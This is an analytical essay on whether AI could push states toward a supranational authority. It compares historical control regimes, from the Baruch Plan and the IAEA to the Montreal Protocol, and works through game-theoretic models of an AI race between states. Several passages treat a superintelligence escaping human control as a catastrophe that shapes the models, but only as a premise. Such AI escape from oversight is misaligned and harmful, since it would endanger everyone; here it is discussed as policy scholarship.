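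They added two more reasons in an E-International Relations essay, *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* Democratic governments find it harder than emperors did to hold unwilling minorities by force. Peace and military alliances have also made it cheaper for a small country to defend itself. Joint institutions can thus encourage states to break up. If NATO provides defence and the European Union provides a market, Scotland or Catalonia has less reason to stay in the United Kingdom or Spain. By the same logic, an international agency that tested AI models for everyone would remove one more reason for a small nation to stay inside a large state.

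Scholars disagree about whether the post-war increase ended the older trend or only interrupted it. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* treats decolonisation as partly masking a continuing movement towards larger units, visible in the succession of leading powers from the Dutch to the British to the Americans. Taagepera's area figures partly support this reading. His curve implies an effective number of about 34 in 1925 and 29 in 1995, while the actual values were 9 and 24. Decolonisation therefore brought the world back near its long-term trend after a period of unusual concentration. He also calculates that the number would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, and Tibet, Kashmir and the Sikh region became independent. By population, however, the curve implies about 6 for 1995 and the actual figure was 15, so the world had become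 much more fragmented than the trend implied.

The anthropologist Robert Bates Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, considers whether political growth took a new form in the twentieth century, in which frightened nations voluntarily gave up some autonomy to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. The century had plenty of war and population growth, which his field usually treats as the causes of larger states, but the average population of nations rose only modestly. Graber found a strong statistical relationship between this kind of federation and population density. But it rests on eleven observations, one per decade, from a century in which many things changed together. United Nations members have also kept nearly all their legal authority, so joining is a weak substitute for merging.

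### How many governments would be efficient?

Alesina and Spolaore's model helps explain why states might merge in one period and divide in another. It describes a trade-off between the savings from sharing a government and the disadvantages of sharing it with people who want different things.

In a simple version of the model, the world's people live evenly spaced along a line one unit long, and each person's position represents the policies they prefer. N countries of equal length divide up the line. Each has a government in the middle, which adopts the policies preferred there and costs a fixed amount k, however many people it serves. The value of a government's services is g at its own position and falls with distance at a rate a, so a person at distance d loses ga × d of that value.

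Each country has length 1/N, so its citizens live 1/(4N) from their government on average. The total cost is

C(N) = kN + ga/(4N)

Adding governments raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the derivative, k − ga/(4N²), equals zero, which gives

N = √(ga/(4k))

If ga = 16 and k = 1, the efficient number is √4, or two. If k rises to 4 and preferences stay the same, it is √1, or one. The full costs are:

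| | One government | Two governments | Three governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ga = 16, k = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = **4** | 3 + 1.33 = 4.33 |
| ga = 16, k = 4 | 4 + 4 = **8** | 8 + 2 = 10 | 12 + 1.33 = 13.33 |
| ga = 64, k = 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 8 + 8 = **16** | 12 + 5.33 = 17.33 |

In the last row, people care four times as much about having a government close to their own views, so two governments are efficient again despite the higher fixed cost. In general, one government is more efficient than two when k is greater than ga/8.

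AI safety could raise k. Suppose every government needed its own laboratory for testing the most capable models, and enough specialists to inspect data centres. A country of five million would need almost as much equipment and expertise as one of five hundred million. If people everywhere also wanted roughly the same thing from the tests, such as models that will not help anyone make a pathogen, ga would be low and a single shared body would be efficient. By contrast, rules on what a chatbot may say about religion or politics take few resources to write, and people disagree about them strongly, so under the economic model many governments would be better than one.

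The calculation can therefore give different answers for different tasks, although each government in the model provides everything its citizens receive. It also leaves out harm that crosses borders. If one country's careless laboratory could endanger everyone, having separate governments would add a shared risk to the expense of duplicated equipment, and the case for a common authority would be stronger than it would be based on k alone. But a single authority's mistake would affect the whole world at once.

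People will not necessarily choose the efficient number of countries. Suppose ga = 16 and k = 3, and citizens of each country share the cost of its government equally. The total burden of tax and distance is 7 with one government and 8 with two, so one is efficient. But a person at the far end of the line would bear 11 under one government (3 in tax and 8 in distance) and 10 under two (6 in tax and 4 in distance). That person would rather secede, while people near the centre would lose heavily from the split. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that the world will generally have too many countries unless, as they specify in the working-paper version of *On the Number and Size of Nations*, suitable redistribution compensates those who would otherwise leave. A global AI regulator might similarly have to pay the countries whose preferences were furthest from its rules.

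In a review published by the Independent Institute, the economist David Friedman objects that this conclusion depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. If the loss from distance rose faster than distance itself, a small group at the edge could suffer very large losses and still lack the votes to change anything. Democracy could then leave countries too large instead of too small. The trade-off between shared costs and differing preferences remains, but the prediction that voters will create too many countries does not hold in general.

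### The merger that has never happened

The British Empire, the largest state in Taagepera's data, held about a quarter of the world's land at its peak. A forecast of a single world state extends the trend beyond any observation, from a quarter of the land to all of it. On Taagepera's curve, halving the number of states takes 365 years, whether from 2,000 to 1,000 or from two to one. Yet the final merger would be the first to leave no rival state outside. Taagepera writes that "extrapolation is not prediction" and that the mechanism behind the trend still needs a quantitative explanation.

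The record is also a poor guide to how long a world state would last. Among 78 large states that had risen and fallen, the median time spent above half their maximum size was 130 years, and Taagepera found no change in this over five millennia. A world state might break up as quickly, or it might last much longer because it would have no foreign enemies.

Atlases would also not show many forms of supranational authority. If every government gave one agency the final say over large AI training runs and kept all its other powers, the map would not change. Counting states can show whether countries are merging, but not whether they are handing particular decisions to a body above them.

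## Did earlier technologies lead states to create an authority above themselves?

New technologies have often led governments to agree on common rules, but seldom to create a body that could overrule them. It helps to compare the main cases by whether states coordinated, whether the rules bound states that objected, whether outsiders could inspect, and whether a state could leave.

### Telegraphs and aircraft

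In the 1850s, telegrams often stopped at European borders, where a clerk wrote out the message and handed it to a colleague on the other side to send on. Twenty governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 to join their telegraph lines into one network. They adopted Morse code for international messages and agreed on how to set charges. Each government could still stop any private telegram it considered dangerous to the state, and could leave the union after giving notice. Nobody needed to check that members were using the agreed code, because a country that used a different one would only have cut itself off.

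Aircraft could drop bombs as well as carry mail, and governments responded by claiming sovereignty over their airspace. The Paris Convention of 1919 recognised that sovereignty as complete. It also gave a joint commission a small supranational power to change the technical rules for every member with three-quarters of the votes. The Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced it and set up today's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has less power over members that disagree. A government that cannot follow an ICAO standard need only notify ICAO, except that the rules for flight over the high seas bind all members. ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but each government decides which foreign airlines to keep out. Members can leave on a year's notice.

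Between the two conventions, some campaigners wanted states to go much further and hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, keeping only light aircraft. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi 2021) describes such plans from around the time of the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference. The League would have used its own air force to enforce international law and police disarmament. It would also have run an airline, which supporters hoped would bind countries together through trade and travel (Zaidi, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*).

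*World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces the idea's wide appeal in Britain to the beliefs that international law could prevent war and that there was no defence against bombers. The second belief anticipated Herz's argument that new weapons had broken the state's "hard shell". But governments kept their bombers. Article 45 of the United Nations Charter kept a small part of the plan. It asked members to hold air force units ready for joint action, but the units were to remain national, and no UN air force ever formed. The belief that there was no defence against bombers was also exaggerated. British fighters guided by radar defeated the German air force over Britain in 1940, although bombers later destroyed many cities.

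### The plan for an Atomic Development Authority

Campaigners turned from aircraft to atomic energy after August 1945, but a few scientists had taken it up earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within about four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The US State Department then asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out what the United States should propose to the commission.

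Their answer was *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946. They thought a simple promise not to use atomic weapons was unrealistic, and that adding inspectors would not make it safe. The difficulty was that making fuel for a power station involves most of the same steps as making explosive for a bomb. If nations ran the plants, inspectors would have to work out what each nation intended to do with the product. The consultants therefore wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to do all the dangerous work itself. It would:

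- own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium;
- build and run all the plants that made material suitable for bombs;
- carry out all research on atomic explosives.

Countries could build research reactors and safe kinds of power station under licence. If anyone other than the Authority opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, whatever the owner's explanation. Having the Authority own the mines seemed practical because experts then knew of only a few sources of good uranium ore. The Authority would also have to lead the world in atomic research, because otherwise its staff might not recognise a new danger.

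The consultants also planned for the collapse of the system. A country could always seize the plants on its own territory, so they proposed spreading the plants around the world so that no country would be far ahead if that happened. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, but that one which seized a plant might need only twelve months. The Authority could therefore give other countries some warning, but it could not physically stop a determined government from breaking away.

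### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to lead the negotiations largely because Congress and conservatives trusted Baruch. On 14 June 1946, Baruch set out *The Baruch Plan* (1946) in a speech to the UN commission. He kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as making a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. The United States would wait until the whole system was in operation before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

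The order of the steps favoured the United States. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, which would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. It would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

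Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons first, and their owners would destroy them within three months. Since only the United States had any, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals because they left out international control. Stalin let him add permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

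On 30 December 1946, the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not specifically place the control system under the Security Council, that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first.

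The vote was ten to none, but the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. According to a 1972 study for the US Congress, available from govinfo, the Council sent the report back for more work in March 1947, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports in the summer of 1948. The General Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

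### Why the plan failed

Some historians blame the American terms. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* claims that the plan's authors "quietly intended" it to fail so that both countries could continue their bomb programs. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). American officials had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept pursuing the plan mainly for propaganda, but that does not show that Baruch meant to fail from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he had other motives for his changes, such as protecting the United States if the Soviet Union broke the agreement and leaving more of the nuclear industry in private hands.

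Baruch's stand on the veto lost him Soviet goodwill and gained him little. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The commission's final report came close to agreeing. According to a newspaper account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the report acknowledged that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence. The Authority would have had the final say over atomic energy, but states would still have held the force needed to back its decisions.

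The case against Stalin rests on better evidence. In August 1945 he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years after the negotiations, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Gromyko's memory might be unreliable after so long, but his account fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time. If he was right, a more generous American offer would also have failed.

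Inspections also posed a problem that goodwill might not have solved, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where the Soviet atomic plants were, and so what to bomb. The Soviets had reason to fear such an attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic plants bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had also called for the United States to threaten war. If such threats had worked, they would have created a supranational authority by coercion. But the American public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners had little idea where to drop them.

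Many American officials also expected the United States to keep its lead for a long time, so they had little reason to give it up for a treaty. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail and that better diplomacy alone would probably not have saved it. To succeed, it might have needed something like Stalin's death in 1945, or two countries of roughly equal strength. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single case, since one large shock could have changed the outcome.

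More encouragingly for AI governance, these cases also show that a frightening technology can lead governments to adopt proposals that would normally seem extreme, especially when world politics is already unsettled. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to hand them over. But support was often shallow, and many of the plan's supporters dropped it as soon as it seemed to require sacrifices. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* presents the plan as one of several competing schemes for controlling the bomb, shaped as much by their designers' views of international politics as by the danger.

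### Inspection on unequal terms

In 1953 President Eisenhower tried a different bargain, Atoms for Peace, in which the United States would share some nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. This led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Summerscales calls a weaker version of the authority planned in 1946. The agency inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. By the time it was founded, prospectors had found far more uranium than experts had expected, so controlling the mines was no longer realistic. The programme backfired in India and Pakistan, which both received peaceful nuclear help and later built bombs.

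The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA its main job, which is to check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five do not have to accept checks. In return for the other members doing so, they promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they still have their arsenals more than half a century later.

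Most countries accepted these terms anyway. Many had a powerful ally to protect them, and few wanted their neighbours to have a bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably helped limit the number, along with American alliances and pressure.

But the treaty binds only the countries that join it, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. A member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If a member cheats, the IAEA's board can report it by majority vote to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto penalties.

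Iran tested these arrangements in 2026. On 9 September, the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged breach of its obligations to the Security Council (Diao and Shadati, *Iran's Assembly of Experts Calls for Considering Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Iran then told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026), though it promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. By 23 November, members of its parliament had registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Tserkovny, *Iran's Parliament Is Ready to Formalise Withdrawal*, 2026). As in 1946, the dispute over inspection had become tied to the fear of attack, and Iran could lawfully escape its obligations by leaving the treaty.

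### Coal, steel and Euratom

The European Coal and Steel Community had the powers that most of these bodies lacked. Its High Authority could tax coal and steel companies, examine their records and fine them, and governments could not block every decision they disliked. The 1951 treaty was to last fifty years and had no exit clause.

Coal and steel were old technologies by 1950, so a new invention cannot explain the Community's timing. After the war, France had tried to keep control of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, but the United States wanted West Germany to recover and help resist the Soviet Union. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, therefore proposed to put both countries' coal and steel under a common authority. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France would get secure access to German coal, and West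 Germany would get equal treatment five years after its defeat.

Britain was Western Europe's largest coal producer and faced the same military technology as France, but it refused to join the common authority for coal and steel. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, objected to handing vital industries to an undemocratic authority responsible to nobody. Britain had not lost the war, and its leaders did not need a new way to live beside Germany. Politics explains why six governments accepted the authority and Britain did not, though technology helps explain why Schuman chose coal and steel, which any country needed for a large army.

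Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a better test of whether a new technology can lead states to create an authority above themselves. The same six countries signed its treaty in Rome in March 1957. Nuclear research was too expensive for most of them to pursue alone, and the Suez crisis of 1956 had made them nervous about imported oil. They gave Euratom some of the powers that Oppenheimer's group had wanted to give a world authority. It legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants, and its inspectors can visit those plants at any time. But the treaty exempted material for defence, and France tested its first bomb in 1960.

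On the day the six states founded Euratom, they also founded the European Economic Community, which dealt mostly with ordinary trade. If advanced technology were the main force behind integration, Euratom should have grown faster. But governments kept favouring their own reactor programmes, and Euratom stayed small while the Economic Community developed into the European Union. Euratom's inspections survived, but its members kept the nuclear industry and weapons largely under national control. Its original treaty had no exit clause until the Lisbon Treaty added one in 2009, and Britain left in 2020.

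### Germ weapons and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a ban without inspectors can fail. It forbids members to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the veto applies there too, and any member can leave on three months' notice. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. Members spent several years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme while exposing the secrets of legitimate laboratories and drug companies.

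The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful global agreement on a dangerous technology. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and later to phase it out. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls.

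Trade rules gave reluctant countries a reason to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a company could not escape the limits by moving to one of those countries and still supply the main markets. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 helped pay their costs. It also helped that few companies made CFCs and the largest could profit from selling substitutes.

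The protocol has a supranational element. A two-thirds majority, including most of both the richer and the poorer members, can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered and bind those that voted against. In practice, members have made these changes by consensus, and adding a new chemical requires each country's agreement. A country may also leave on a year's notice once it has been a member for four years. Countries report their own production, and no international inspectors visit factories. But scientists can measure the chemicals in the air, and in 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Later studies traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions then fell sharply.

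### How AI compares

| Case | Did states coordinate? | Were objectors bound? | Was there inspection? | Could a state leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph union, 1865 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Civil aviation, 1944 | Yes | Only over the high seas | Safety audits | Yes |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No; it failed | Planned | Planned, with ownership of dangerous plants | No right to leave proposed |
| Coal and Steel Community, 1951 | Yes, among six | Yes | Yes, of companies | No exit clause |
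| Euratom, 1957 | Yes, among six | Yes | Yes, except for defence | Since 2009 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mostly | No | Yes, except in the five nuclear-weapon states | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | On paper | No | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | On tighter limits for listed chemicals | Self-reporting, plus measurements of the air | Yes |

Some AI rules would be as easy to agree on as Morse code. For instance, if governments adopted a common format for reporting test results, none would gain much by using a different one. Limits on training powerful models would be closer to atomic controls, since inspectors would again have to tell peaceful from military work without exposing secrets.

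Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why AI may be harder to control than the bomb. Private companies develop most of it, and other countries can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous model. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but AI's military value has no obvious ceiling. The world had also seen Hiroshima before it debated the Baruch Plan, and there may be no such clear warning about AI. In 2021 they also listed some more hopeful differences, such as the openness of AI research and less hostile relations between the great powers. Since then, the leading companies have started publishing much less about how they train their models, and relations have worsened, with the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips.

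Controlling those chips might be a way to control AI, as controlling uranium was supposed to be for atomic weapons in 1946, because very few companies can make the chips. But uranium turned out to be common, and better training methods could reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. There could also be much less warning than with atomic weapons. Baruch thought a country that seized an atomic plant might need a year to build a bomb, but a government that seized a data centre holding a finished model could use the model at once.

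If dangerous models required only ordinary computers, AI would be hard to monitor, like biology, where a small laboratory is easy to hide. As long as they require large numbers of advanced chips, an AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and forbid members to sell chips to countries outside it. But industry found affordable substitutes for CFCs, and no country relied on CFCs to keep up with its military rivals. A government that gave up the most capable AI would have nothing equally powerful to replace it.

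The Coal and Steel Community would be hard to repeat on a world scale. France and West Germany had just been through a ruinous war, and both depended on American protection. The United States and China have no common protector and no recent defeat to overcome. A group of allied democracies might find it easier to create a common AI authority, but its decisions would not bind China.

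## Would a race for advanced AI end in agreement or in one winner's rule?

Unlike an atomic bomb, which endangers the country it falls on, a superintelligence that escaped human control could also ruin the country that built it. Some theorists think this shared danger would give rivals a better reason to agree than they had in 1946. Others expect the race to have a winner, which might then be strong enough to rule everyone else. Either outcome could put an authority above existing states, but only an agreement would need their consent.

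### A game for two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when both sides would gain by agreeing. Two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4 from slower and safer progress. If at least one races and there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −5. If there is a catastrophe, both get −100. A lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise wins. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and in the first version of the game the probability of a catastrophe is still q.

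A state that races while the other holds back can expect

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

This is more than 4 only if q is below 6/110, or about 5.5 per cent. The table shows what a state can expect from each combination of choices. In the last column, a second racer doubles the danger.

| What happens | Risk of 2% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 10% with one racer, 20% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
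| The state races alone | 7.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the rival races | −6.9 | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −7.75 | −18 |

At 2 per cent, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.45 each. Each would get 4 if neither raced.

If q is 10 per cent, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. A state that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by doing the same and −1 by racing, so neither would want to break an agreement that it expected the other to keep. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (−7.75) than by holding back (−14.5), because the rival would expose it to the danger anyway and racing gives it an even chance of coming first. A race that both sides expect would therefore go ahead despite the risk of catastrophe. This holds for any q below 100 per cent, as long as the second racer adds no danger.

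It could stop a race if the second racer added much more risk, perhaps because each side cut more corners with the other close behind. When a lone racer's risk is 10 per cent, holding back becomes the better response to a rival who races once the second racer adds about 6.6 percentage points. In the last column the second racer adds 10 points, and holding back is then better whatever the rival does.

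Governments are seldom certain what a rival will do. If q is 10 per cent whether one state races or both do, a state should hold back if it is more than about 57 per cent sure that its rival will too. It would need to be 92 per cent sure if q were 6 per cent, but only 27 per cent sure if q were 20 per cent. Inspectors would therefore matter most when the danger was just large enough to make agreement worthwhile. If q is below 5.5 per cent, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and inspection alone would not be enough.

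Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse a similar game for RAND, an American research organisation. Each country develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, and a rushed AGI costs both countries c. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

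(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating when its rival does not. If c is larger than this gain, both countries can keep to the normal pace, but each will still want to accelerate if it believes the other will. The report leaves for later work the possibility that a second racer adds to the danger.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if ordinary AI already brings large benefits at the normal pace and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because a country that cheats then risks losing many rounds of benefits. This suggests that agreement would become harder as AGI seemed closer. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that build up along the way, such as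 misuse and proliferation, could instead make cooperation more attractive.

Whether agreement is feasible also depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a game much like the one above, except that holding back is worth nothing. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, agreement becomes feasible once the risk reaches 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. One reader replied that leaders might not calculate this way. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning quickly as a matter of personal survival.

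### When would self-interest favour a moratorium?

Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, who modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety precautions, and the highest score wins. Precautions run from 0 to 1, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the level

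s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and e is the enmity between them, from 0 to 1. The range of possible capabilities is μ, and a larger μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five run an 80 per cent risk. Two teams with half as much enmity take full precautions.

Knowing about rivals can make this race more dangerous. If the two most hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the leader neglects safety whenever it sees the other close behind.

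In this model, a disaster is no worse for teams that hostile than a rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be much worse, and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could then be in a state's own interest. In their model, published in May, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W = 1 and does as well as the winner if W = 0. If the winning state loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer damage C.

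A state that wins after pausing always keeps control, and a state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing it. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, while warning that such estimates are very uncertain. Racing also makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on

B = 0.15/σ

where σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. For two equally capable states, the thresholds work out as follows:

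- Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−B)) − 1
- Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.3)(e^B − 1) − 1

| Winner's advantage and unpredictability | Lowest C for pausing with a rival that pauses | Lowest C for pausing when the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a state would join a pause if it thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. It would pause alone only if it thought losing control was almost nine times as bad. Roussel and colleagues call the region between the two thresholds Trust, because both states would like to pause but each will do so only if it believes the other will too. They call the region below it Preemption, where both race, and the region above it Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing any assurance.

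Unequal states can also end up in a region called Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. Once C reaches about 1.4, the frontrunner does better by pausing even if the laggard races, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning. But if the frontrunner pauses, the laggard does better by racing until C reaches about 3.6. If C were 2, these states could not agree to pause, although two equal states could. This fits Zaidi and Dafoe's suggestion that the Baruch Plan might have been more likely to succeed between countries of similar strength.

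A pause in the equations is weaker than a lasting moratorium. It only slows a state down, and one of the two states still builds a safe superintelligence even if both pause. A state that pauses while an equally capable rival races therefore keeps an 18 per cent chance of winning, which is why pausing against a racer can be worthwhile. Under a permanent ban, a state that kept its word would have no such chance. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one state always wins. A higher σ makes agreement easier mainly because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

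They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it does not show how a president would weigh losing control against winning, which is what C stands for.

They also list several simplifications, the most important being that states choose only once. Real competitors could slow down or speed up as they watched each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a continuing race between two firms, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes more likely the further the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because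 existing models stay risky until safety knowledge catches up.

Both firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the Stag Hunt. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

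Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, since a firm that hides its best models can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose their precautions once and cannot react afterwards. When competitors can respond to each other, openness lets each see that the other is still holding back.

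### What governments believe about the race

These models can predict what governments will do only if governments see the dangers and rewards in roughly the same way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn the United States that if it races China, China might overtake it, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI.

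They argue that a race could lead to war partly because AI is hard to measure. Governments can count planes and missiles but can only guess at what a rival's best model can do, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. Competition could also tempt them to give AI a part in decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous. They also argue that a race would raise the risk of losing control of AI, because it would leave less time and money for safety research and let the least cautious competitor decide how much risk everybody ran.

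People who favour racing often assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if rivals believe this too, they have a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it, which makes racing much less safe than it looks. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues doubt, however, that China is racing towards superintelligence. Its government does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it aims to get there first. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But President Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Rendall and colleagues fear that such talk could push China into a race it has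 not yet joined.

They also think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, since few leaders would risk a nuclear exchange over something they did not believe in. But it would also remove the fear that makes agreement attractive in the models.

Experts disagree just as widely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, though it notes that many people hedge between them. The first group expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others and keep control of its AI. They value winning highly and think catastrophe is unlikely, so on their assumptions the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second group expects humanity to lose control, which makes racing look close to suicidal. The third expects AI to replace much human work without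 letting one country overpower the rest, so both the prize and the catastrophe would be smaller than the game assumes.

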